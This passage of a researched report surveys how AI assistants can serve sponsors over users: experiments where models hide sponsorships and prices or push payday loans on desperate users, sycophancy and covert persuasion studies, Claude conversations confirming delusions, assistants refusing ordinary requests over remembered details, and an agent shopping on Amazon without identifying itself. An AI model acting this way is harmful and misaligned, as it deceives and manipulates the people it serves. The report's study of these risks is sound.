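- leave out the fact that a recommendation is sponsored;
- hide a sponsored product's flaw, such as its price;
- promote a paid service for a task that it could do itself;
- recommend a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user.

Researchers tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. In the main test, the model worked for a flight-booking site that asked it to prioritise certain airlines. It had to recommend either an ordinary flight to Mumbai at $500 to $699 or a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials.

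The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys (64.1%), than to users who seemed poorer, such as warehouse workers (48.6%). If everyone took the advice and each fare was at the midpoint of its range, the richer group would pay about $116 more on average than the poorer group for the same journey. The gap widened when the models reasoned before answering.

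Wealth may not explain all of this. The well-off users in the prompts wanted to fly to a concert, a retreat or a holiday, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or trouble with a landlord. The poorer users' situations, as much as their incomes, might have made a model less likely to steer them toward products that pay the provider.

In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked to book. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway. The researchers, who used GPT-4o to grade the replies, found no false statements about fares, flight times or stops. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the flight's price 21% of the time. The models had no instructions to hide the price, and none about whether to disclose the sponsorship, so a provider that wants a label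 on every paid recommendation should have ordinary software attach it.

In the most disturbing test, users wrote that they were short of rent, couldn't afford a brother's insulin or had gambled away their savings. The prompt instructed the model to promote two payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost, but only when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. An expensive loan may be better than going without insulin, but it is hard to see how one benefits someone who has just gambled away their savings. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in no more than 1% of trials, so the prompt didn't force the other models to do so.

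Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest is an unreliable safeguard. When Wu and colleagues added this instruction to the flight test, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. A company that relies on such an instruction has to test whether it works on its own model.

### What assistants on the market do

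In both studies the researchers wrote the promotional instructions themselves, so the results show what models can do when given such instructions, but not whether any company gives them. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to follow such instructions. Still, a sentence or two in a prompt was enough to produce this behaviour, and thousands of companies write prompts for assistants that run on other firms' models.

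ChatGPT has carried adverts since February 2026, although OpenAI's chief executive once called advertising a "last resort". OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By late October, the adverts were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

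According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adverts appear only on the Free and Go plans, usually below the answer and with a label. Relevance and advertisers' bids determine which advert comes first. To choose adverts, the system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, can also use past chats and memory. OpenAI says it keeps adverts out of conversations about health and politics and doesn't show advertisers anyone's chats. People on the Free plan can remove adverts without paying if they accept fewer messages and features.

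OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and the system's design partly supports this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate language model interprets the chat and nominates possible adverts, and that ChatGPT can't see the chosen advert unless the user shares it. A model can't favour advertisers for paying if it has no information about who is paying. The models in both experiments, by contrast, had information about which products to promote.

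Even if adverts run on a separate system, a provider could still steer users toward advertisers' products through training, though more slowly. OpenAI has said nothing to suggest that it trains ChatGPT this way, but outsiders can't inspect the training. They could ask the same few thousand shopping questions before and after a group of companies starts advertising, and count how often each company's products appear in the answers. No such test seems to be public.

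A newer format, Sponsored Agents, is closer to the experiments. OpenAI began testing it with selected American advertisers in September. A user who clicks an advert can start a labelled conversation with an assistant that the business sponsors (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). The assistant can answer questions and link to the business's website. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the original one and from ChatGPT's own answers.

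This resembles the labelled persuasion condition, in which 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book. An important difference is that the user has deliberately gone to talk to a seller, as they might in a shop, and can return to ChatGPT for a second opinion. It is unclear whether people distinguish the seller from ChatGPT when both appear in the same app, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do.

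Critics expect the separation between adverts and answers to erode. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* warns that adverts could move into the answers themselves. AdGuard's *ChatGPT is rolling out ads* cites a December 2025 report that OpenAI had considered putting sponsored content in its replies, though OpenAI chose the more cautious design of keeping the two separate. The report is weak evidence of intent because it is second-hand and AdGuard sells ad-blocking software.

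For now, assistants that act for people mostly earn money in ways other than advertising. Dots is available only on plans without adverts, and Muse doesn't carry any, though Meta is exploring commerce. Commissions are harder to trace than adverts. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in 2025, it said that shops would pay a small fee on each purchase and that the fee wouldn't affect which products appeared. OpenAI's advertising terms don't cover such fees, and it isn't clear whether purchases through Dots' Wallet carry one.

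The conflict is clearest when a shop runs the assistant, as Amazon and Walmart do. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* observes that Walmart's assistant, Sparky, works for Walmart. Shoppers may well expect that from a shop's own assistant, but they have less reason to expect it from one presented as working for them. Britain's competition regulator, quoted in Futurism, sees a greater risk of manipulation where assistants "optimise for engagement, conversion, or other commercial objectives".

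### Prices set from personal data

Steering changes which product a user sees. A seller can also change a product's price based on what it knows about the buyer, which critics call surveillance pricing. Suppose a shop normally charges $90 for a pair of headphones. If it learns that a customer has told her assistant to spend up to $120, it can offer them to her for $119. She gets what she asked for within her limit, but pays $29 more than the normal price.

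An assistant may have access to its user's spending limit, salary, deadlines and past purchases, far more than a shop can usually infer from browsing. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls assistants "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing". The danger depends on whether that information reaches the seller. This can happen because the assistant reveals it by accident, as in the bargaining experiments where assistants revealed their users' budgets, or because the provider is also the seller or has a deal with one.

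It is unclear how common the practice is. Hedges (2026) testified to the US Senate in August that data companies sell personal signals to retailers, which use them to help set prices for specific consumers, and that the practice is opaque by nature. But *Privacy and prices* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which some researchers say that individual prices are only a matter of time, which implies that they aren't yet routine. There is no good evidence that Muse, Dots or ChatGPT passes on personal data for this purpose.

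Personalized prices can help some buyers, since a shop that can charge rich customers more may offer a discount to someone who couldn't afford the standard price. But the seller decides who gets which price, and it will discount only for people who wouldn't otherwise buy. A poor person who urgently needs a flight to a funeral may therefore pay the most.

Legislators have started with disclosure here too. New York requires shops that set prices this way to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (quoted in First Insight's *Retailers Under Fire For Covert “Surveillance Pricing”*). Shoppers can't tell from this notice whether they are paying more than other people, or how much more, so they can do little except leave. A notice such as "you are paying $29 above our usual price" would give them something to act on. The Consumer Federation of America (2026)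 counts more than 40 state bills in 2026 on surveillance pricing and dynamic pricing, which changes prices with demand, and warns that some laws confuse the two.

An assistant could also work against such prices by requesting a quote without identifying its user, comparing it with the price the user sees when logged in, and reporting the difference. *Privacy and prices* suggests going further and training an assistant to pose as a buyer who won't pay much. Sellers would soon learn to distrust assistants that all made this claim, so the anonymous quote would probably work for longer. It also doesn't require the assistant to lie, though it does require a provider that gains nothing from the higher price.

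## Influence on opinions, decisions and habits of reliance

An assistant that can persuade a reader to choose a sponsored book can also argue for a position on a tax, a vaccine or a marriage. On those subjects, the user can't check the advice afterwards by comparing prices.

### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does, and at its best it works by giving reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgement, for instance by hiding the aim or exploiting loneliness. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or the user's interests. It can arise without anyone intending it, because models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

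Philosophers dispute exactly where manipulation begins, but a workable test is whether the user would still be convinced, and wouldn't feel cheated, after reading the assistant's instructions and learning what it had left out. If so, the influence was legitimate. The test requires the user to understand what was disclosed, and the bookshop experiment suggested that a label may not be enough for that.

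A man who thinks the Moon landings were faked asks an assistant about them. It tells him that astronauts left reflectors on the Moon and that observatories still bounce lasers off them. This influence passes the test because he would have no grounds for complaint if he learned that the assistant was trying to change his mind.

Suppose a company instructs its assistant to argue against each user's view of a welfare policy, in passing and without arousing suspicion. This is manipulation even if everything the assistant says is true, because the plan would fail if users were told about it.

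Comforting replies are harder to classify. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister tells an assistant she wants to cut off contact, and it replies that her feelings are valid and she deserves better. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users value such validation as emotional support, while others say it contributes to isolation by making people feel justified in ending relationships. The woman may have no complaint if she wanted sympathy and knows the assistant takes her side by default, but she has been misled if she took the reply for an outside opinion.

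### Dense factual argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told the models to use various strategies, such as storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best and moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

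A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and were paid to research them in advance. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions in text chats, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

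| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. Normally the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. A listener may be more likely to hear the one argument that appeals to them, or may take a long list as a sign of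 a strong case.

The second possibility is worrying because many of the claims are false. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were accurate overall, but the share was lower in the most persuasive conditions. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage would shift opinions by about 16 points and that roughly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

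The false claims look more like a by-product of persuasiveness than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it persuaded people no better. But listeners didn't catch the errors. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much listeners thought it had lied or made things up. So the accuracy of a persuasive assistant depends mostly on the people who build it.

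Voters' support for candidates is harder to shift than their views on single issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Support moved by two or three points on a 100-point scale, more than political adverts usually produce. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points. The shifts reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where fewer people had firm loyalties.

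The models were told to stick to facts, yet those arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims. This happened in several countries and with several models. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, so by the disclosure test much of this was ordinary persuasion, except for the false claims.

The effects fade. About a third of the shift in the American election experiment remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% of the shift from GPT-4o in the 2025 issue experiments. In the longest follow-up, five to ten months after the contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, these people heard the case only as part of an experiment, while someone who uses an assistant daily could hear it again.

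### From opinion to action

A changed opinion doesn't reliably lead to a changed action, but a conversation with an AI can influence what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, after an AI conversation of about seven minutes. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

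How much each version of the AI changed opinions was uncorrelated with how many petition signatures it won. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An assistant could therefore affect politics without changing anyone's opinion, by prompting only one side's supporters to act. However, signing a petition takes very little effort, so these results may not apply to more demanding acts such as queuing to vote.

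Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. But about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Personalisation and memory

The evidence so far doesn't support the common expectation that an assistant's knowledge of its user will be its most powerful means of persuasion. In the 2025 issue experiments, personalised arguments gained only 0.43 points over impersonal ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

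The models in the issue experiments had at most a participant's stated view, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political party. An assistant with access to someone's email might find messages showing that she is still angry about her father's long wait for an operation, and could build an argument about health spending around that wait. Nobody seems to have tested personalisation with that much personal information.

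An assistant's memory of a user can also distort its help without any attempt to persuade. Yang, who ran the experiment with the altered letter, collected 118 public reports of how assistants use what they remember about users. In one report, a user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Another assistant refused an unrelated technical request because the user had once mentioned sleeping badly.

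Yang searched for such complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They do show a fault that is almost the reverse of sycophancy, because the assistants gave too much weight to what the user had said before rather than to what the user was saying now. A provider that trains a model to resist its users more could easily replace sycophancy with this fault.

### Agreement with the user

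In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with an assistant that either shared or opposed their opinion. Participants found the like-minded assistant more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the user's personality had little effect. The credibility an assistant gains by agreeing with users can therefore carry over to other subjects, whether or not the assistant deserves it.

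In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

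The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic one were about a point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic assistant also rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. People still rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

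It is hard to say how much of this comes from flattery. In a companion experiment with invented conflicts, the non-sycophantic replies agreed with the human consensus that the person was in the wrong, so part of the gap could have come from criticism in that group. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral assistant for comparison. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The measures differ from Cheng's, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that one agreeable chat may do less damage than the first experiments implied.

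The commercial incentive for sycophancy is better established. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that users rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The ordinary assistant in that experiment scored about as well as the sycophantic ones. A company that makes its model blunter may therefore see its ratings fall.

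### Selection of what the user sees

An assistant can mislead a user without saying anything false by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that this misleads even a perfectly rational user who believes the examples come from the world rather than from their own theory.

Suppose someone has to guess a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers. The true rule is "any rising numbers", but she suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and gives her idea a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. For simplicity, suppose the true rule is the only alternative and one in ten sequences drawn from it also fit her idea.

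A sycophantic assistant shows her 2-4-6, then 10-12-14, then 20-22-24. Each is a valid example of the true rule. Each is also ten times likelier if her idea is right, so each multiplies her odds by ten:

1/4 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 250

She is now 99.6% sure of something false. If the examples had been drawn honestly from the true rule, there would have been a one in a thousand chance of three in a row fitting her idea, and a single sequence such as 3-8-20 would have refuted it.

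People responded in much this way when the researchers tried a task of this kind. Sycophantic selection made them more confident and less likely to find the true rule than people who saw random valid sequences. Even with GPT's default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third. Similarly, a user might ask for evidence that a colleague is undermining him and receive five real incidents from his inbox, but none of the messages in which she helped. A better assistant would also look for the helpful messages without being asked.

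### Attachment to a human-like partner

AI assistants take people's side, as friends always have, but they are available at any hour and have no needs of their own. This may make friendships seem like more work.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some had no AI, while the others discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points on the rating scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family.

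Their satisfaction with their social lives averaged 5.51 out of 7, slightly below the neutral group's 5.70, but they didn't spend less time with other people. They also didn't become less humble about their own opinions, as critics of sycophancy often predict. However, the assistants in this trial forgot everything between conversations, and one that remembered personal details about the user might produce a stronger attachment. The trial also lasted only three weeks, which is too short to show whether the dissatisfaction grows or whether people get bored of constant approval.

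### Handing decisions over

Experiments can't show how often assistants do this sort of damage in ordinary use. The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

In one study, researchers counted a person as disempowered when the person's beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions didn't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each problem. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Repeatedly asking "what should I do" about important decisions would count as moderate,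 and handing over many decisions in several areas of life as severe. The grader was within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or invented information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

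In the worst transcripts, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them the evidence was "CONFIRMED". Claude more often agreed with a belief the user already had than invented something, and the user then built on its answer. Other users had Claude write their messages to partners word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. Some regretted it at once, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

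The researchers found signs of actual harm in fewer conversations. Users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% and acted against their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't usually return to tell the assistant. Harm was more common among users who were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Some had given it a name and an anniversary, and kept files to continue the relationship in the next conversation.

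User ratings are a poor way to detect the problem. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when a user had acted and regretted it, but above average when a user had come to believe something false. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the users changed.

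Dependence can also be practical. Someone who lets an assistant write every difficult email may after a year find it hard to write one alone. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill doesn't always make people less powerful, since few are worse off for being unable to navigate by the stars. The loss matters when people need the skill to check the assistant's work or to work out what they themselves think or want.

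The clearest measurements of lost skill come from schools. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with no chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. There seems to be no comparable trial of adults who let an assistant handle their correspondence or personal decisions for months. If the school result applies to them too, an assistant could limit the loss of skill by sometimes asking for the user's own draft first.

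### Persuasion outside paid experiments

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a topic they didn't choose with a model instructed to convince them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group kept the normal assistant. A third group also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

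The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by an estimated 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. After the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, 40% of the secretly targeted group still never encountered the subject. But people whose conversations offered more chances to bring it up heard more than twice as many arguments and were no more convinced, so brief asides seem to be unpersuasive as well as rare. The targeted group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

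This is strong evidence that a company could not easily swing opinion with one hidden instruction. It may even overstate the effect, since people's views on basic income are unusually weakly held. But the researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they didn't train the model to persuade, although such training can make a large difference.

The result also applies much better to politics than to private life. Elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in a week in September 2026, according to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite. An assistant can influence a user's opinion of basic income only if the subject comes up. A user who asks whether to leave her husband has already raised the subject, wants an answer and may act on it the same day.

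Persuasive assistants can also do good. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had. These conversations seem to work the same way as political persuasion, through patient replies full of specific evidence. A model that couldn't change anyone's mind couldn't help someone who doubts the Moon landings, so it makes more sense to restrict hidden aims and false claims than persuasion itself.

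### Small effects and large audiences

When millions of people use the same AI assistant, it can change the result of an election even if its effect on each person is too small to notice. Suppose 10 million people vote and 3 million of them use the same assistant. If it moves 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, 30,000 votes change sides and the margin changes by 60,000, or 0.6% of all votes, and some elections are closer than that. The 1% is an assumption, and secret persuasion in a heated campaign could well have no effect.

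As with investment advice, a bias in a widely used model pushes all its users the same way, while human advisers' biases partly cancel out. Wide use also matters for private decisions, because even a rare problem can occur in many conversations. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, at the rate found for Claude about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality.

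Crude attempts at mass influence are easy to spot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and people noticed quickly. For subtler cases, Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, which could repeat the same questions over time, as in the test for favouritism towards advertisers. Such audits are cheap and should detect a new slant that affects everyone. They would be much less likely to detect a slant that appears only after months of conversation with a particular user, because an auditor's test account has no such history.

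## How control over data and decisions gathers in a few companies

A slanted assistant loses users only if they notice the slant and can switch without giving up too much. Users give up more by switching when their assistant has learned more about them, so a provider that already knows a lot about its users has less need to treat them well.

### The cycle of data and delegation

Suppose a man connects his email to an assistant so that it can track his parcels. It reads his order confirmations, which also show his shoe size, his favourite shops and his habit of returning trousers. The assistant can now buy clothes that fit, so he lets it. It learns more from his purchases and returns, and he lets it order the groceries and then book the family's travel. After a year it has learned that his daughter can't eat sesame, that he'll pay extra to avoid changing planes, and which of his sister's messages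 need an answer the same day.

Each step is sensible, but it also puts rivals further behind. A slightly better assistant would serve him worse for the first few months because he would have to teach it everything again, a burden economists call a switching cost.

A new assistant with access to his mailbox could replace some of that knowledge in minutes by reading the same order confirmations. It couldn't read the corrections and standing permissions he gave the old assistant, or the conclusions in the old assistant's memory. The strength of the cycle therefore depends on what he can take with him, and on whether his email company and shops give the new assistant access. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stay with an assistant because of what it remembers.

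### What a captive user is worth

A user who understands the situation will stay as long as the loss from biased service is smaller than the cost of switching. Suppose a woman would need eight hours to teach a new assistant, values her time at $20 an hour, and expects the assistant's early mistakes to cost her $40. Switching would then cost her $200. If she plans two years ahead and the rival is equally good once taught, she will stay as long as biased service would cost her less than $200 over those two years.

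If her current assistant's bias towards its provider's partners costs her $8 a month, she loses $192 over the two years and stays, but at $9 a month she loses $216 and leaves. The provider can therefore bias the service until she is about $200 worse off. Twenty million users like her would lose $4 billion over two years, or $2 billion a year, without any of them having a good reason to leave.

The provider would receive only part of the $4 billion. In the earlier example of the two flights, the user lost $400 and the booking site gained $100. At that ratio, the provider would collect $1 billion.

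The ceiling is higher for users who don't notice the bias, since they won't leave even when they should. It is lower if the rival is clearly better. Competition for new users also returns some of the money, because a company that expects to profit from loyal customers later will spend heavily to win them now, perhaps on a generous free plan. That spending helps people who haven't chosen an assistant yet, but not those who chose one three years ago.

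A remedy that made switching easier could lower this ceiling. If the woman could move her assistant's memory to a rival in an hour and switching cost her only $40, the ceiling for all 20 million users would fall from $4 billion to $800 million.

### Defaults and ownership

Many people use whichever assistant is already on the screen. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus appeared only when a shopper clicked an icon. In May 2026 its replacement, Alexa for Shopping, began answering queries in the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

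Companies pay a great deal to be the default. Evidence in the American case against Google's search monopoly showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The judge later barred Google from exclusive distribution deals, including those for its Gemini assistant. A default assistant also gets a user's data first, which gives it a head start over competitors.

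A company has a further advantage if it owns the services its assistant uses. Google, which makes Gemini, also owns Gmail and Android, and Meta, which makes Muse, also owns WhatsApp and Facebook Marketplace. Such a company may already hold years of a user's data. It doesn't need anyone's permission to connect its assistant to its own services, and it can refuse to connect a competitor's assistant.

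Smaller sellers can lose out too. Zac and Gal, who study competition, found that conversational assistants direct shoppers towards established brands, whereas ordinary shop searches favour best-sellers. So a new, cheaper product may fail because assistants seldom mention it, even if shoppers would have liked it.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) makes the best-known case against leaving assistants to the big platforms. A platform agent is an assistant that a platform company controls and that serves the company's interests. The company may already have an established platform, like Amazon, or be building one, like OpenAI. An agent advocate serves only its user.

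Platforms already stand between buyers and sellers, or between readers and writers, and profit from both sides. Users have some defences. For example, a guest who liked an Airbnb flat can arrange the next stay directly with the owner, and a shopper can read reviews elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to do this less as they leave everyday transactions to an assistant.

They also expect surveillance to do more harm. Targeted advertising today relies on statistical guesses, and most people ignore most adverts. A platform agent would know its user as well as a close friend does and could time its suggestions accordingly. Personalisation added little in the political persuasion experiments, though those models knew far less about each person than a platform agent would. The claim about lock-in is more secure because it assumes only that users can't move the agent's memory to another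 service.

An agent advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could block tracking, merge several social media feeds into one, or run a group chat across different messaging services. In a sale, the buyer and seller would each have their own representative, and neither would depend on a go-between that earns money from both.

Kapoor and colleagues want capable open models, which anyone can download and run, because a small company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google depends on the owner's continued goodwill. They want governments to provide computing power, since a good assistant may need more than a home computer has. They also propose credentials for assistants, common protocols, and independent clearinghouses that would check transactions between assistants for fraud and collusion.

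People who propose building AI advocates loyal to their users take several objections seriously. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model is loyal to its user. A company that starts by building advocates may give in to the same temptations as any other company. People might prefer the platform's product for its convenience, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that assistants can escape the network effects that defeated those attempts. A new social network is useless until a user's friends join, but an advocate could help its first user by working with the services that person already uses. This is a good answer as long as those services give the advocate access.

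### The threat to the platforms

Platforms have strong reasons to resist AI assistants. *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistants threaten the business that made the platforms powerful. A platform such as Google or Amazon decides what its users see and sells the best positions. Google earned $264 billion from advertising in 2024. An assistant that goes straight to the right product skips the sponsored results, and an advert that only software has seen is worth little to the advertiser.

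In this account, the platforms' usual defences are weak. A platform can offer its own assistant, but Amazon's assistant can't book a flight and then a taxi to meet it. A platform can also restrict or charge for its API, but an assistant that reads the screen and clicks like a person doesn't need the API. Lin and colleagues therefore predict, but don't endorse, sabotage by platforms, such as pop-ups that confuse an assistant, page designs that keep it scrolling pointlessly, or visual cues that draw it to a promoted product.

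If they are right, the big platforms' position is less secure than Kapoor and colleagues fear. But users may gain little, because the assistant's provider then decides which products reach them, collects their data, and can sell the prominence that shops used to buy from Amazon. The two papers disagree mainly about which companies will gain control.

### Amazon as owner and as target

In April 2025 Amazon introduced its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which buys products from other shops' websites without the customer leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 it made the feature part of Alexa for Shopping, which also uses a customer's full shopping history, preferences and audio data. Genasci Smith and colleagues see a conflict of interest because Amazon gains from keeping shoppers in its app, recording what they buy elsewhere and favouring its advertisers, and doesn't tell shoppers how the assistant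 weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

Amazon has been less open to assistants made by other companies. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, contains an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. In a letter of 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of entering the store covertly, and Amazon sued within days.

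Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar law in California. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026, the trial judge found "strong evidence" of a violation, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She barred Comet's assistant from Amazon and told Perplexity to destroy the data it had gathered there. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

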